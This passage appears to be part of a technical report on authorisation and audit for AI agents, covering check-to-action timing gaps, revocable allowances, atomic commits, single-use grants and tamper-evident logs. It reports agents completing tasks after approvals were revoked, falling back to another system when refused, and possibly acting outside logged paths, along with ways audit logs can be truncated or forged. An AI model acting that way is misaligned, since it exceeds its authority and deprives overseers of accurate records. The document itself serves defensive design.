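In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a benchmark for this fault in agents. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment where agents handle simulated banking, messaging, travel and office work. They removed tasks about hidden malicious instructions and tasks that needed fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They then read the correct sequence of calls for each task and labelled 56 as vulnerable, because an early call reads something that a later call assumes is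 unchanged. The label means only that a badly timed change could cause an error.

They tried three defences on an agent that used the language model GPT-4o.

- Prompt rewriting: a language model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- Monitoring: GPT-4o labels pairs of tools that could form a vulnerable check and use, and a monitor halts the agent before it completes such a pair. The monitor detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans.
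- Tool fusing: software joins the two calls into one, so that the model does not deliberate between them. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

Together, the defences reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. This result is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain why the share starts at 12% when it reports that 55 of 66 plans were vulnerable. The timing result is clearer. Most of the gap was the model's thinking time, and taking the model out of the gap helped far more than asking a model to spot or avoid the problem. A gateway gets the same benefit by making its final check after the agent has finished planning.

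Jiang and colleagues later tested ten open-source web-browsing agents on nine constructed cases and five real websites. In one case, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs $600 or less, but the price rises from $500 while the agent is planning to $700 by the time it clicks. In other cases, items moved around the page or a one-time password expired. All ten agents failed on at least one of these kinds of change. Agents that identify a button by its place in the page's code, rather than its position on the screen, often coped with layout changes. No design prevented errors when a price changed, because the agent was still clicking the right button. The supplier hold is similar because the supplier and the invoice are correct and only the status has changed.

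Their defence records changes to the page while the agent plans, checks the record just before the click, and cancels the click if anything has changed. This shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but can't close it, because the website controls the page and can alter it at any moment. The defence may also cancel clicks unnecessarily, because it responds to any recorded change, while the paper says a change causes a fault only if it alters what the action refers to. On a page with rotating advertisements, that could stop many valid clicks.

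*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) collected 39 papers on the security of agents' actions, and only these two were about this fault. Rashidi argues that several other weaknesses also arise because a system checks authority once and then trusts it indefinitely. Interest has grown quickly. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026), published a few months later, lists seven recent systems that move enforcement closer to the moment of execution.

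### Approval and allowance

Bhadane and colleagues address the problem by separating an approval from an allowance. An approval is a recorded decision, by a person or an authorised agent, that an action may be taken. An allowance is the gateway's permission to carry out one specific action now, and it lapses when the facts it depends on change. The approval still remains in the record as a true account of the decision.

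In the claim payout described earlier, the design works as follows.

1. The claims agent approves the $4,800 payout, which is under its $5,000 limit.
2. The controller, which does the work of the policy engine, rebuilds the case from a log of events. It checks the approval, the agent's authority, the evidence, the policy version and whether anyone could reverse the payment.
3. The controller issues an allowance and stores the decision read set, the complete list of facts, values and rule versions that the decision relied on. Here the list includes the $4,800 estimate and the $5,000 limit.
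4. A revised estimate of $7,200 enters the log before the payment goes out. The estimate is in the read set, so the controller marks its decision as stale and decides again.
5. The new amount needs senior review, so the payment waits while a reviewer looks at the claim.
6. If the reviewer approves, the controller checks all the current requirements again before it issues a new allowance.
7. The connector that holds the payment credentials confirms that the allowance is still current immediately before it sends the money.

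If a third estimate brought the loss back to $4,800, the old allowance would still be invalid, because the log still contains the earlier change. A program that compared only the old and new amounts would miss that change. This matters when someone has acted on the second estimate, for instance by asking the claimant for more evidence.

A simpler system that reran all its rules at dispatch would also have stopped this payout, as Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge, because $7,200 is over the limit. The allowance makes a difference when every rule still passes but the facts behind the approval have changed. Suppose the supplier's bank details change after the manager approves the $12,000 payment, and the finance team then confirms the new account. A fresh check finds a valid approval, a confirmed account and no hold, so it permits the payment. But an allowance tied to the old account number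 has lapsed, so someone has to decide whether the manager's approval covers the new account.

### The 42-case replay

To test their design, Bhadane and colleagues wrote 42 cases, 27 with a fault and 15 without. Each case is an ordered list of events, such as documents, approvals and proposed actions. The proposals are scripted instead of coming from a live agent. They replayed the cases through their own controller and through a comparator that decides only once, when an action is proposed.

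| Measure | Decides once | Decides again after relevant changes |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals found that a later change had invalidated | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Affected actions held before dispatch | 0 | 14 |
| Affected effects compensated afterwards | 0 | 1 |
| Faults caught that were already present in the proposal | 8 | 8 |
| Adverse effects, among 23 actions that the final facts ruled out | 15 (65.2%) | 1 (4.3%) |
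| Proposed actions sent to a person | 5 of 43 (11.6%) | 14 of 43 (32.6%) |
| Sound cases held unnecessarily | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

In the one adverse case under the new design, the facts changed after a valid dispatch but before the outside system completed the action, so no check at dispatch could have caught the change. In the sound case that the controller held, the amount had changed but stayed within the same limit. The earlier permission lapsed because of the change, even though a new decision would have allowed the action.

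The design sent nine more actions to a person and prevented 14 adverse effects. That would be a worthwhile trade-off for insurance payouts, but the ratio depends on the mix of cases. Later changes invalidated an approval in 15 of the 42 cases, while in a real company most approved payments probably go out without anything changing after approval.

The comparison with the simpler system is also weaker than the table suggests. Bhadane and colleagues wrote the rules, the cases and the expected outcomes. Their comparator could not check again, so of the 23 actions that the final facts ruled out, it caught only the eight with faults at the outset and missed the 15 whose faults arose later. The replay shows that the controller follows its specification, but not that it outperforms a policy engine that reruns its rules at dispatch, which would detect many of the same changes. The researchers did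 not test that alternative or measure how much delay their design adds.

A second comparison tested whether the controller needs to separate relevant changes from irrelevant ones. One version decided again after every change to a case, and the other only after changes in the read set. On five extra cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events, the first version made 74 new decisions and withdrew five allowances needlessly, while the selective version made no new decisions and no needless withdrawals. On the original 42 cases, however, the first version made only four more new decisions than the selective one (23 against 19), and both found all 15 invalidated approvals. Selectivity is therefore most useful for records that change often. If staff often edit suppliers' telephone numbers and delivery notes, an allowance tied to the whole supplier record would keep lapsing unnecessarily.

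Selectivity is risky because the read set may be incomplete. If it omits the supplier hold, placing a hold will not invalidate the allowance, and the payment will go out. Bhadane and colleagues recommend widening the set or asking for a review when the dependencies are uncertain. Their test cannot show how often real read sets are incomplete, because they chose both the relevant facts and the irrelevant events. A company can reduce the risk by having software record every fact the engine reads, rather than having someone list them, but the record will still omit any fact that no rule uses.

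### Making the check and the effect one step

A check immediately before dispatch still leaves a short gap before the action takes effect. To close it, the final check, the use of the allowance and the effect must form one ordered step, so that any other change happens either before or after it. If a hold comes first, the step fails and no money moves. If the payment comes first, it was valid when it took effect, and the hold applies to the next one.

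Databases can do this with a conditional write. Suppose the supplier records and the payments are in the same database, and every change to a supplier's record raises its version number by one. The policy engine has read version 17, which shows no hold.

```
begin transaction
    lock the supplier's record
    if supplier.version = 17
        write the payment
        commit
    else
        cancel, read the record again and make a new decision
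```

The hold at 10:05:00 raises the version to 18, so an attempt to write the payment at 10:05:01 fails. Without the lock, another program could place the hold between the comparison and the write. The finance team's software must also use the lock, or it could change the record while the payment is in progress.

Many web services offer a similar check without a shared database. The sender includes the version label it last saw, called an ETag, and the service refuses the write if the label has changed. *AID-Guard* (2026), a design for controlling what agents do with delegated authority, requires the target to enforce such a condition whenever permission depends on something that can change there.

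A version number protects only the record it belongs to. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release. Someone then withdraws the only approval for it, but the release has not changed, so the version check passes and the system publishes it without authority. Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories for faults, since fixed, in three deployed agent products. In 12, the approval never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the system still accepted the approval after the facts had changed, such as when someone rewrote an approved script.

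Checking the approval and the version separately can also fail. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves on to version 8, and someone issues approval 4 for that version and then withdraws it. Approval 3 is still live and version 8 is current, so a program that wants one live approval and one current version finds both, although no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's rule therefore requires one complete justification *J* that satisfies every required piece of evidence *s*:

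∃*J* ∀*s* valid(*J*, *s*)

The faulty program checks ∀*s* ∃*J* valid(*J*, *s*) instead, which lets it combine evidence from different justifications.

Santos-Grueiro's experiments suggest that agents do not reliably make these checks themselves. Five language models received the authorisation rule in their instructions. When nobody notified them that an approval had changed, all five usually completed their tasks with unauthorised effects, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all of these effects for three of the models, but fewer for the other two.

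In a further test, agents fixed bugs and then tried to publish the code after someone had revoked the approval. A version check alone let through all 12 attempts to publish to the production system, while a check of the complete justification let through none. In 11 of 12 cases where the agent had no warning, it then published to a test system that its instructions allowed as a fallback, so the refusal didn't end the task. The study is a preprint whose author built both the tasks and the defence, but the version check could not have caught these revocations under any task design.

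### Single-use grants

Permission to make one payment must not work twice. *From Intent to Execution Grant* sets out requirements for this in a profile called EBL-Core. Under this profile, a favourable decision gives the agent no authority until the system issues a separate grant for the exact action. The grant starts in the state ISSUED and can then become CONSUMED, EXPIRED or REVOKED, all of which are final. When the gateway presents the grant, the system checks the current conditions again and, if they hold, marks the grant as CONSUMED in a step that no other request can interrupt.

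In each of 100 trials, 32 requests tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded and produced one effect. In another 100 trials, an attempt to revoke a grant competed with an attempt to use it, and every grant ended in a valid state. Employees of Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology wrote the paper, and their software kept the grants in memory. The results show that a program can follow the rules, but not that the rules would hold through a crash or a network failure between several gateways.

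Deciding when to mark a grant as consumed is harder if the effect happens in another system. If the gateway marks it before sending the payment and the connection fails, the grant is gone but the payment may not have happened. If the gateway waits for the bank's reply first, a second request could use the same grant. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) adds a RESERVED state to solve this. The issuer reserves the grant for one transaction and marks it as consumed only after it has proof that the effect is permanently stored. It releases the grant only if it has proof that the transaction can never complete. A timeout doesn't count as proof, so a grant can stay reserved indefinitely if nobody can establish what happened.

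The issuer also promises that the facts behind the grant will not change while it is reserved. An expiry time can't replace that promise, because a manager may withdraw the approval before the grant expires. The database stores a receipt in the same transaction as the effect. The agent should not record the order as placed until it has the receipt, or it may plan its next steps around a purchase that failed.

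He and Yu tested a prototype with simulated purchasing agents in 28 situations, each repeated 100 times. The database's strongest built-in protection allowed every write when a policy had changed or someone had revoked an approval, because those facts were outside the database. The researchers report that their design handled all 28 situations correctly and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per transaction.

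One of the 28 results contains an error. An agent orders 60 units when existing commitments have risen to 45 and the limit has fallen to 80. He and Yu report that the more lenient version of their design correctly accepted the order because 60 + 45 ≤ 80, but the sum is 105. Earlier in the paper, they use the same numbers as an example of an order the system must reject. Either the test or the account of it is wrong, so their claim that no invalid write got through needs an independent check. The stricter version rejected the order because it refuses any transaction whose inputs have changed. When 20% of transactions had changed inputs, the strict version completed 80.1% of all transactions and the lenient version completed 92.8%, which is an advantage only if the lenient version accepts the right orders.

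### When the target has no such operation

A bank will not join a transaction in the company's database, so the company controls when it sends the payment but not when the bank commits it. *AID-Guard* excludes providers from its retry and recovery procedure if they offer neither a shared transaction nor reliable handling of repeated requests. Few companies can be that selective about their banks, so they need other ways to limit the damage.

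The simplest is to shorten the gap. If a typical supplier goes on hold once a year, the chance that it does so during a particular ten-second gap is about one in three million:

10 / 31,536,000 ≈ 0.00003%

Cutting the gap to a tenth of a second reduces the chance to one in 300 million. For accidental changes to a single payment, either figure is probably small enough to ignore. But an attacker can time a change to the supplier's bank details to fall within the gap, and a revocation makes every payment in the gap wrong.

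A reservation can give the payment and the hold a definite order. Before dispatch, the gateway places a reservation in the register that keeps the supplier's status unchanged until the bank replies. If the finance team places a hold before then, the register queues it and warns the team that a payment is in progress, so they can call the bank immediately. Santos-Grueiro proposes something similar for cases where one service keeps the approvals and another keeps the record that the agent would change. The approval service issues a single-use reservation for the exact action, with a time limit. The limit has to be longer than the slowest normal transfer so that the reservation doesn't expire before the bank commits the payment.

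The company can also have the gateway queue each payment for 15 minutes, then repeat all the checks before sending it. Without the repeated checks, a payment queued before a revocation would still be sent after it. The hold would have stopped all 360 payments in the earlier ledger incident, because the engineer declared the incident 12 minutes after the fault began. The delay hardly matters for an invoice due next month, but it is too long for a customer waiting at a checkout.

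Idempotency keys address a different risk, that of making the same payment twice. Suppose the gateway sends the $12,000 and the connection drops before the bank replies. If the gateway resends the request, the supplier may receive $24,000. An idempotency key identifies the intended payment. The bank stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns that result without paying again. The gateway should create the key from the invoice, because if an agent made up a new key for each attempt, the bank would not recognize the retry. *AID-Guard* requires the provider to refuse a request that reuses a key with different contents, such as another amount.

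A key does not keep the check valid. If the supplier goes on hold after the first attempt, a retry could be the request that pays them, because the first may never have reached the bank. Bhadane and colleagues therefore require a new decision before each retry. If that decision is to refuse, the gateway should ask the bank what happened to the first request, but not resend it. If the bank can't answer, someone has to compare the company's records with the bank statement.

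If an action has already caused harm, the company can try to compensate for it. It might ask the bank to recall the transfer, ask the supplier to return the money, or deduct the amount from the supplier's next invoice. Each of these is itself a high-impact action that can go wrong. If the supplier returns the money and the agent also deducts it from the next invoice, the supplier loses $12,000. Bhadane and colleagues treat recovery as a separate operation that needs its own authority. It should also have its own idempotency key.

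### Harms that remain

Compensation can't restore the only copy of deleted data, and it can come too late for other effects. A thief may have withdrawn the $12,000 before the recall request arrives, or other people may have acted on the result. If an agent wrongly cancels a hospital's supply order, reinstating it doesn't help a patient whose treatment the hospital has already postponed.

A perfectly ordered step does not prevent all of these harms either. If the finance team places the hold at 10:05:10, one second after the bank commits the transfer, the payment was valid under every rule, but the thief still has the money. Only a delay before settlement would have given the company a chance to stop the payment.

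Disclosure leaves even less time for a check. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee excludes information that has already been revealed, because once a message leaves the company, there is no later commit that the system could withhold. If the company wants to delay emails that contain customer data, it has to hold them in its own mail queue and run the final check when each message leaves that queue.

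## Recording the checks for later review

Months after the $12,000 payment, an auditor, an insurer or the supplier may ask why the gateway allowed it. By then the hold may be gone, the policy may have changed and the company may be using a different agent. The decision record, the stored account of one decision, therefore has to show why the payment was allowed, based on the information the policy engine had at the time.

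### The fields that a reviewer needs

| Question | Fields that answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the agent ask to do, and for whom? | The exact action with all its details; the agent; the person or organisation behind it; the delegation and approval |
| What did the engine rely on? | Each state's value; checks that failed; checks that the rules did not require |
| Where did the facts come from, and how current were they? | Each state's source, the time at which it was true there, and the time of the fetch |
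| Which rule applied? | The policy version and the clauses that settled the outcome |
| What was the decision? | The outcome, its time, and any override with the name of whoever signed it |
| Did the effect match the decision? | The request as sent, and the target's confirmation |

Logs often omit the details of an action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields for agents cover the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A company could therefore meet the minimum with a payment record that omits the payee.

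In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), each record includes the combined identity behind the action as well as the agent's name, because the name alone is not enough to identify who acted. Each record also links to the original request, the parent agent's record and the record of the tool that carried out the work. With those links, a reviewer can trace a payment that began with a helper agent.

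A missing field can make a question permanently unanswerable. In *Auditable Agents* (2026), testing a rule against a record has three possible results: the action complied, the action violated the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. For example, if a rule requires a hold reading to be less than two seconds old but the record stores only the fetch time, nobody can tell whether the engine followed the rule.

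*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) also recommends logging rejected and escalated attempts, because these records show what the system refused and why. They may also be the only sign that an agent tried to split a blocked payment into smaller ones.

*Faramesh* records authorisation decisions but not their side effects, so its log alone could not confirm that the bank had paid. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a pair of records to narrow this gap. The first identifies the request that the system authorised and the second identifies the request that it sent, so a reviewer can check that they match. The proposal is an individual draft from a company, Keel API, and is not a standard.

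*Brain API* (2026) compared its decision record with the log of an ordinary admission checker, which accepts or rejects one request at a time. A reviewer could answer all six of the paper's audit questions from the decision record, and two from the log. Two of the six questions were about alternatives, which such a checker never receives, so the difference would probably be smaller for a payment that the engine can only permit or refuse.

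### The record of the 10:07 payment

Suppose the company has since added a rule about holds, but the $12,000 still goes out. Someone changed the supplier's bank details at 10:03, and the finance team placed the hold at 10:05. The record might look like this, with invented reference numbers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Transfer $12,000 to supplier 208, account ending 73, for invoice 5519, version 2 |
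| Agent and principal | Payment agent 7, for the accounts manager, under delegation 31; no sub-agents |
| Approval | Number 914, by the manager at 10:00:00, for supplier 208, invoice 5519 version 2 and $12,000 |
| Policy | Supplier payments, version 12, clauses 3 to 9 |
| Failed checks | Fraud service gave no reply at 10:06:55 and answered a second query |
| Checks not required | Delivery of the goods, which the manager confirmed before approving |
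| Override | None |
| Outcome | Permitted at 10:07:00 |
| Record saved | 10:07:00, before the gateway released the payment |
| Request as sent | 10:07:01, identical to the permitted request |
| Bank's confirmation | Reference 60412: $12,000 to account ending 73, committed at 10:07:09 |

The last two entries arrive after the engine has saved its decision. The system should add them as new, linked entries instead of editing the old one.

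The record also lists the states that the engine read.

| State | Value | Source | True as of | Fetched | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, delegation and approval | Not revoked | Identity and approval systems | 10:06:59 | 10:06:59 | 2 seconds |
| Payments incident | None open | Incident system | 10:06:45 | 10:06:58 | 30 seconds |
| Supplier hold | None | Copy of the supplier register | 10:02:00 | 10:06:59 | 2 seconds |
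| Last change of bank details | 14 months ago | Copy of the supplier register | 10:02:00 | 10:06:59 | 2 seconds |
| Budget | $12,000 reserved | Budget ledger | 10:06:59 | 10:06:59 | None, because the ledger reserved the money |
| Fraud probability | 0.03% | Fraud service, model version 6 | 10:06:58, using supplier data from 10:02:00 | 10:06:58 | 60 seconds |

The age of the hold reading at the decision was

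10:07:00 − 10:02:00 = 300 seconds

against a limit of two. The copy of the register had stopped updating at 10:02. The engine wrongly counted the reading's age from the fetch, which made it one second old. The same copy hid the change of bank details and supplied outdated information for the fraud score, so three apparently separate checks failed together.

The approval also names no account number, so the record can't show whether the manager meant the account that received the money.

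### Telling four faults apart

A reviewer can't diagnose the payment from the decision record alone. The other evidence needed is the register's own history of changes and the bank statement. For a payment to a supplier that finance had decided to hold, the four likeliest faults look like this:

| Fault | Decision record | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The source was wrong | A fresh reading of "no hold" | The register had no hold for supplier 208 at 10:07, because a clerk entered it for supplier 280 |
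| The reading was old | "No hold", true as of a time before 10:05 | The register shows a hold from 10:05 |
| The rule was wrong | "On hold" with a permit, or no entry for holds at all | The policy version permits payment during a hold, or never asks about one |
| Something bypassed the gateway | No record of the payment, or a refusal | The bank statement shows the transfer |

The 10:07 payment fits the second row. Each fault needs a different repair. If a company mistook this fault for a wrong entry, it might retrain its clerks while the copy kept serving old data. If the policy correctly forbids payment during a hold and the record shows both a hold and a permit, either the engine did not follow its rules or somebody altered the record.

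To find a bypass, the reviewer has to start from the bank statement and look for a decision record that matches each payment, because a search that starts from the records can find only payments that have one. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026), who work at the company AlphaBitCore, tested a program that checks agents' records for signs of a bypass. In 10,000 trials, they inserted writes that had skipped the gateway, and the program rejected every one. But the inserted writes were in the record. Rhodes and Kang treat an effect that never enters the record as a failure of one of their assumptions, which their checks cannot detect.

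An unmatched transfer does not prove that the agent bypassed the gateway either. In a hypothetical case that Zhao wrote for teaching, a mail gateway lists four emails from an agent's account while the agent's own log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The payment company can rule out the last explanation by giving the agent a bank login that no person uses.

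In another of Zhao's examples, a storage migration destroys an hour of the log that should hold approvals. Zhao judges an email from that hour "undecidable" because someone may have approved it, and treats the lost log as a separate finding about record-keeping.

### Judging a payment by the authority of the time

Suppose the company revokes the agent's delegation on Friday. The payments that the agent made on Monday do not become unauthorised, because the delegation was valid then. Rhodes and Kang state this as a formal condition. Let *C* be the contract that sets out the agent's authority, *t* the time of the action and *RL* the log of revocations. Then

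Fresh(*C*, *t*, *RL*) = 1 if and only if no valid revocation of *C* appears in *RL* before *t*

so a revocation at time 5 leaves an action at time 3 valid. Their design applies the condition when a task begins and again at every action that has an effect. A task that began on Monday therefore could not make a new payment after Friday's revocation.

The company may nevertheless want to stop relying on Monday's work. If the agent had registered a new supplier, every later payment to that supplier would depend on that registration. In Rhodes and Kang's design, each execution that passes the checks gets a certificate, which the company can revoke without rewriting the history. After that, later work can no longer use the result, but the record still shows that the agent had authority when it acted.

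The condition depends on when the log received the revocation. If a manager ends a delegation at 10:05 and the log receives the revocation at 10:08, a payment at 10:07 meets the condition even though the agent no longer had authority. The log must therefore record both times, as with pushed revocation events, so that a reviewer can count such payments as unauthorised.

The condition does not validate an approval that lacked authority from the start, such as the junior underwriter's. A valid payment can also still be a bad one, and Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that harmful actions pass every check if the contract permits them.

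### Replaying a decision from stored values

To replay a decision, a reviewer runs the stored policy version on the stored values and compares the result with the recorded outcome. This requires a program that gives the same result every time it runs on the same inputs. Bhadane and colleagues rebuild each case from its event log without calling a language model or looking up outside data. They replayed every case three times under each configuration, and the decision records were byte-for-byte identical.

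Querying the sources again shows their current state, not what the engine received when it checked. At 10:30 the register shows a hold, so a reviewer might think the engine ignored it. If finance clears the supplier on Tuesday, a query on Wednesday shows no hold, and the payment looks correct. Neither query reveals that the engine received "no hold" from a copy that was five minutes old. The register's change history is more useful because it shows when the hold began, but it still doesn't show what reached the engine.

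*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* requires a company to store only enough of the relevant state to check the decision again under its recorded inputs. For the payment at 10:07, that means the values in the two tables and the text of policy version 12. The fraud probability should stay in the record as a number, because the fraud model may give a different result after an update.

Replay can appear to confirm a mistaken decision, because version 12 permits the payment every time it runs with the 10:07 values and the faulty age calculation. The useful next step is to replay the same values with the calculation corrected, which defers the payment because the hold reading has expired. The company can then replay every payment since it introduced the fault to find the others that should have been deferred. This is possible only if it stored the time at which each state was true for every payment,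 including those nobody has complained about.

*Brain API* claims that an auditor can verify its decisions without the engine, the policies or the original inputs. The check confirms that the system chose the highest-ranked option among those marked as passing policy. It does not show that the system applied the policy correctly in marking them, which matters more in a disputed payment.

Storage is cheap for the basic record. Rhodes and Kang report about 1.1 kilobytes, after compression, for a standard execution of eight events. At 10,000 executions a day, 30 days of records take up

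1.1 × 10,000 × 30 = 330,000 kilobytes, or about 330 megabytes

If an agent reads long texts, stored documents and tool replies can add ten to a hundred times as much. A payment decision that depends on six values should stay near the lower figure.

### Making later changes detectable

Someone who sent money to a held supplier has a motive to alter the record afterwards. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a tool that records decisions about what coding agents may do and makes later changes to the record detectable. It uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Any change to the data almost certainly changes the hash. The process has six steps.

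1. The agent requests an action, and an adapter rewrites the request in a standard form.
2. The tool evaluates the request and calculates one hash of the standard form and another of the policy it used.
3. It writes an entry that contains these hashes, the decision, the reason and the hash of the previous entry.
4. It saves the entry to disk, and only then permits the action.
5. Later, it can issue a receipt for the entry, signed with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check who signed it.
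6. An outside party may keep a checkpoint, a short code calculated from all the entries so far.

If *H* is the hash function, the link in step 3 is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Changing "no hold" to "on hold" in entry 50 changes *h*₅₀, so it no longer matches the value stored in entry 51. To hide the change, a forger would have to recalculate every later entry. Someone who controls the computer can do that, so the outside copy is needed to detect it.

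Deleting the newest entries is easier still, because the remaining entries form a consistent chain. Zhou tested this on a log of 600 entries with an outside checkpoint at entry 400. The chain's own check accepted the log both when he cut it to 550 entries and when he cut it to 350. The holder of the checkpoint could detect only the cut to 350. An agent that makes a payment every two seconds adds 1,800 entries an hour, so hourly checkpoints would leave up to 1,800 payments without this protection. For a $12,000 payment, the company could send a checkpoint to the outside party immediately.

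Under the rule in step 4, the tool does not release an action if it cannot save the record. When Zhou made the log files read-only, the tool blocked the action. The rule prevents unrecorded payments through the gateway, but it also means that a log failure stops all payments. A full disk would stop them just as a broken supplier register would, so the company needs spare storage and an alarm that goes off well before the disk is full.

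A valid signature does not guarantee that a receipt matches the log. Zhou used a test key to sign receipts that contradicted the log entries they referred to, for instance by giving a different decision or time. An earlier version of the tool accepted five such receipts because it checked the signature and the log separately and never compared those fields. After he added the comparisons, all 13 test cases gave the expected result.

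The adapter can also lose information before the tool calculates the hash. In Zhou's test, two commands with different effects had the same standard form, so their hashes were identical. If a payment adapter dropped the currency, transfers of 12,000 dollars and 12,000 yen would look the same in the log, and no signature could recover the missing currency.

The tool added a median of 85 milliseconds per action on one computer, which is negligible for supplier payments. Zhou, the preprint's sole author, tested it with scripted actions instead of an agent's own choices. The tests are better evidence of how the mechanism fails than of how well it would resist an attacker.

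### What a signed record cannot prove

The signature shows that the key holder produced the record and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not show that the supplier was free of a hold. The hold reading in the 10:07 record would be wrong even if the record's signature were valid.

In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a checker could tell an intact record from a true one. The records, called receipts, link an agent's statement to the source it cites. The checker rejected all 144 receipts that the researchers had damaged structurally, such as by altering a quotation or the order of events. It accepted all 16 in which the claim shared enough words with the source to pass a simple matching test. The researchers had expected this, since the test compares only words and not their meaning.

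A signature also does not prove that the computer was free of tampering. An intruder who controls the machine that evaluates payments and holds the key can sign a false record as easily as the company can sign a true one. Keeping the key on a separate machine protects it from theft but does not prevent false records if that machine signs whatever the compromised one sends.

A log also cannot rule out events that it never recorded. Zhao proves this with an argument like the one Liu and colleagues used about acknowledgements. An agent that sends two approved emails produces the same log as one that also sends an unapproved third and leaves it out, so no check that reads only the log can tell them apart. Zhao cites a preprint, *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which a hash chain detected none of 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by the agent's own software, while a log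 kept outside that software exposed all 28.

The remedy is a second record that the agent's operators do not write, such as the bank statement. Even this record is better for finding failures than for confirming that there were none. If the company claims that it never pays a supplier on hold, one confirmed payment to such a supplier disproves the claim. To support the claim, someone must match every transfer on the statement with a decision record and with the register's history, and must also know that the agent can't pay through another bank.

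A reviewer can't tell from the records what the manager understood at 10:00. Zhao lists this as impossible to determine even when every log is complete. A click on "approve" is evidence of a decision, but not of how carefully the manager read the invoice.

### Access, privacy and retention

The 10:07 record contains a manager's actions, a bank account and a fraud score. If the supplier is a sole trader, the bank account and fraud score are personal data. Zhao recommends that the second record hold only the fields needed to settle the question, with limits on access and storage. Zhou leaves the agent's raw request out of the evidence because the request may contain secrets or irrelevant data.

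Removing an old entry from an append-only log breaks the chain, so the company can keep personal details in a separate store and put only a reference and a hash in the log. It can then delete the details without breaking the chain. An ordinary hash of a bank account number is not anonymous, because someone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the number before hashing prevents this, as long as the company stores that value with the details and deletes both together.

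Fraud scores need tighter access controls than most fields. A criminal who could read them would learn which payments pass, and an employee might treat a customer as dishonest because of a score that later proved wrong. Agents should have no access to past scores or thresholds. Reviewers checking only whether the gateway followed its rules can use a range, such as "below 0.05%". But they can't tell from a range what would have happened under a stricter threshold, so the company should keep the exact score, with restricted access, for as long as it may need to replay the decision.

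If an appeal shows that a score was wrong, the company should add a correction that anyone who opens the old record will see. Editing the score would hide why the gateway blocked the payment. Customers may be entitled to see data about them, so staff should write their notes knowing that the customer may read them.

### Logging duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act contains the most specific of these duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Its *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be useful for identifying risks and substantial modifications, and for monitoring the system in use. The article lists minimum fields only for certain biometric systems. These fields include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. The article does not require systems to record the age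 of a reading.

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Providers that are financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial-services law already requires. Organisations that use a high-risk system have a similar six-month minimum under Article 26(6), according to the compliance guide *record keeping*.

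These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for some high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for the rest. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services
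- 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law covers, under Annex I

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in technical standards as one reason for changing the rules. As of September 2026, Zhao lists an international standard on AI logging as a final draft and a European one as awaiting approval.

Whether a company's software is in the high-risk class depends on how it is used, not on whether it is an "agent". An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices is probably outside the class, but one that decides who may receive an essential service could be inside it.

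Other duties apply regardless of these dates. For US securities firms, Rhodes and Kang cite two existing record-keeping rules, FINRA Rule 4511 and SEC Rule 17a-4. In December 2025, FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms, also added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report that discusses supervision and record-keeping for agents. Rhodes and Kang match their own design to these rules, but this is a vendor's reading that no regulator has endorsed. The internet draft that Zhao examined requires tamper-evident audit records, but only from those who choose to implement it.

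Six months may be too short for the payment company, even where the law requires no more. A supplier might dispute an invoice a year later, and an investigation into the changed bank details could take longer. The company should keep each record for as long as someone can contest the payment. It should keep each policy version for as long as any record refers to it, because nobody could replay the 10:07 decision without the text of version 12.
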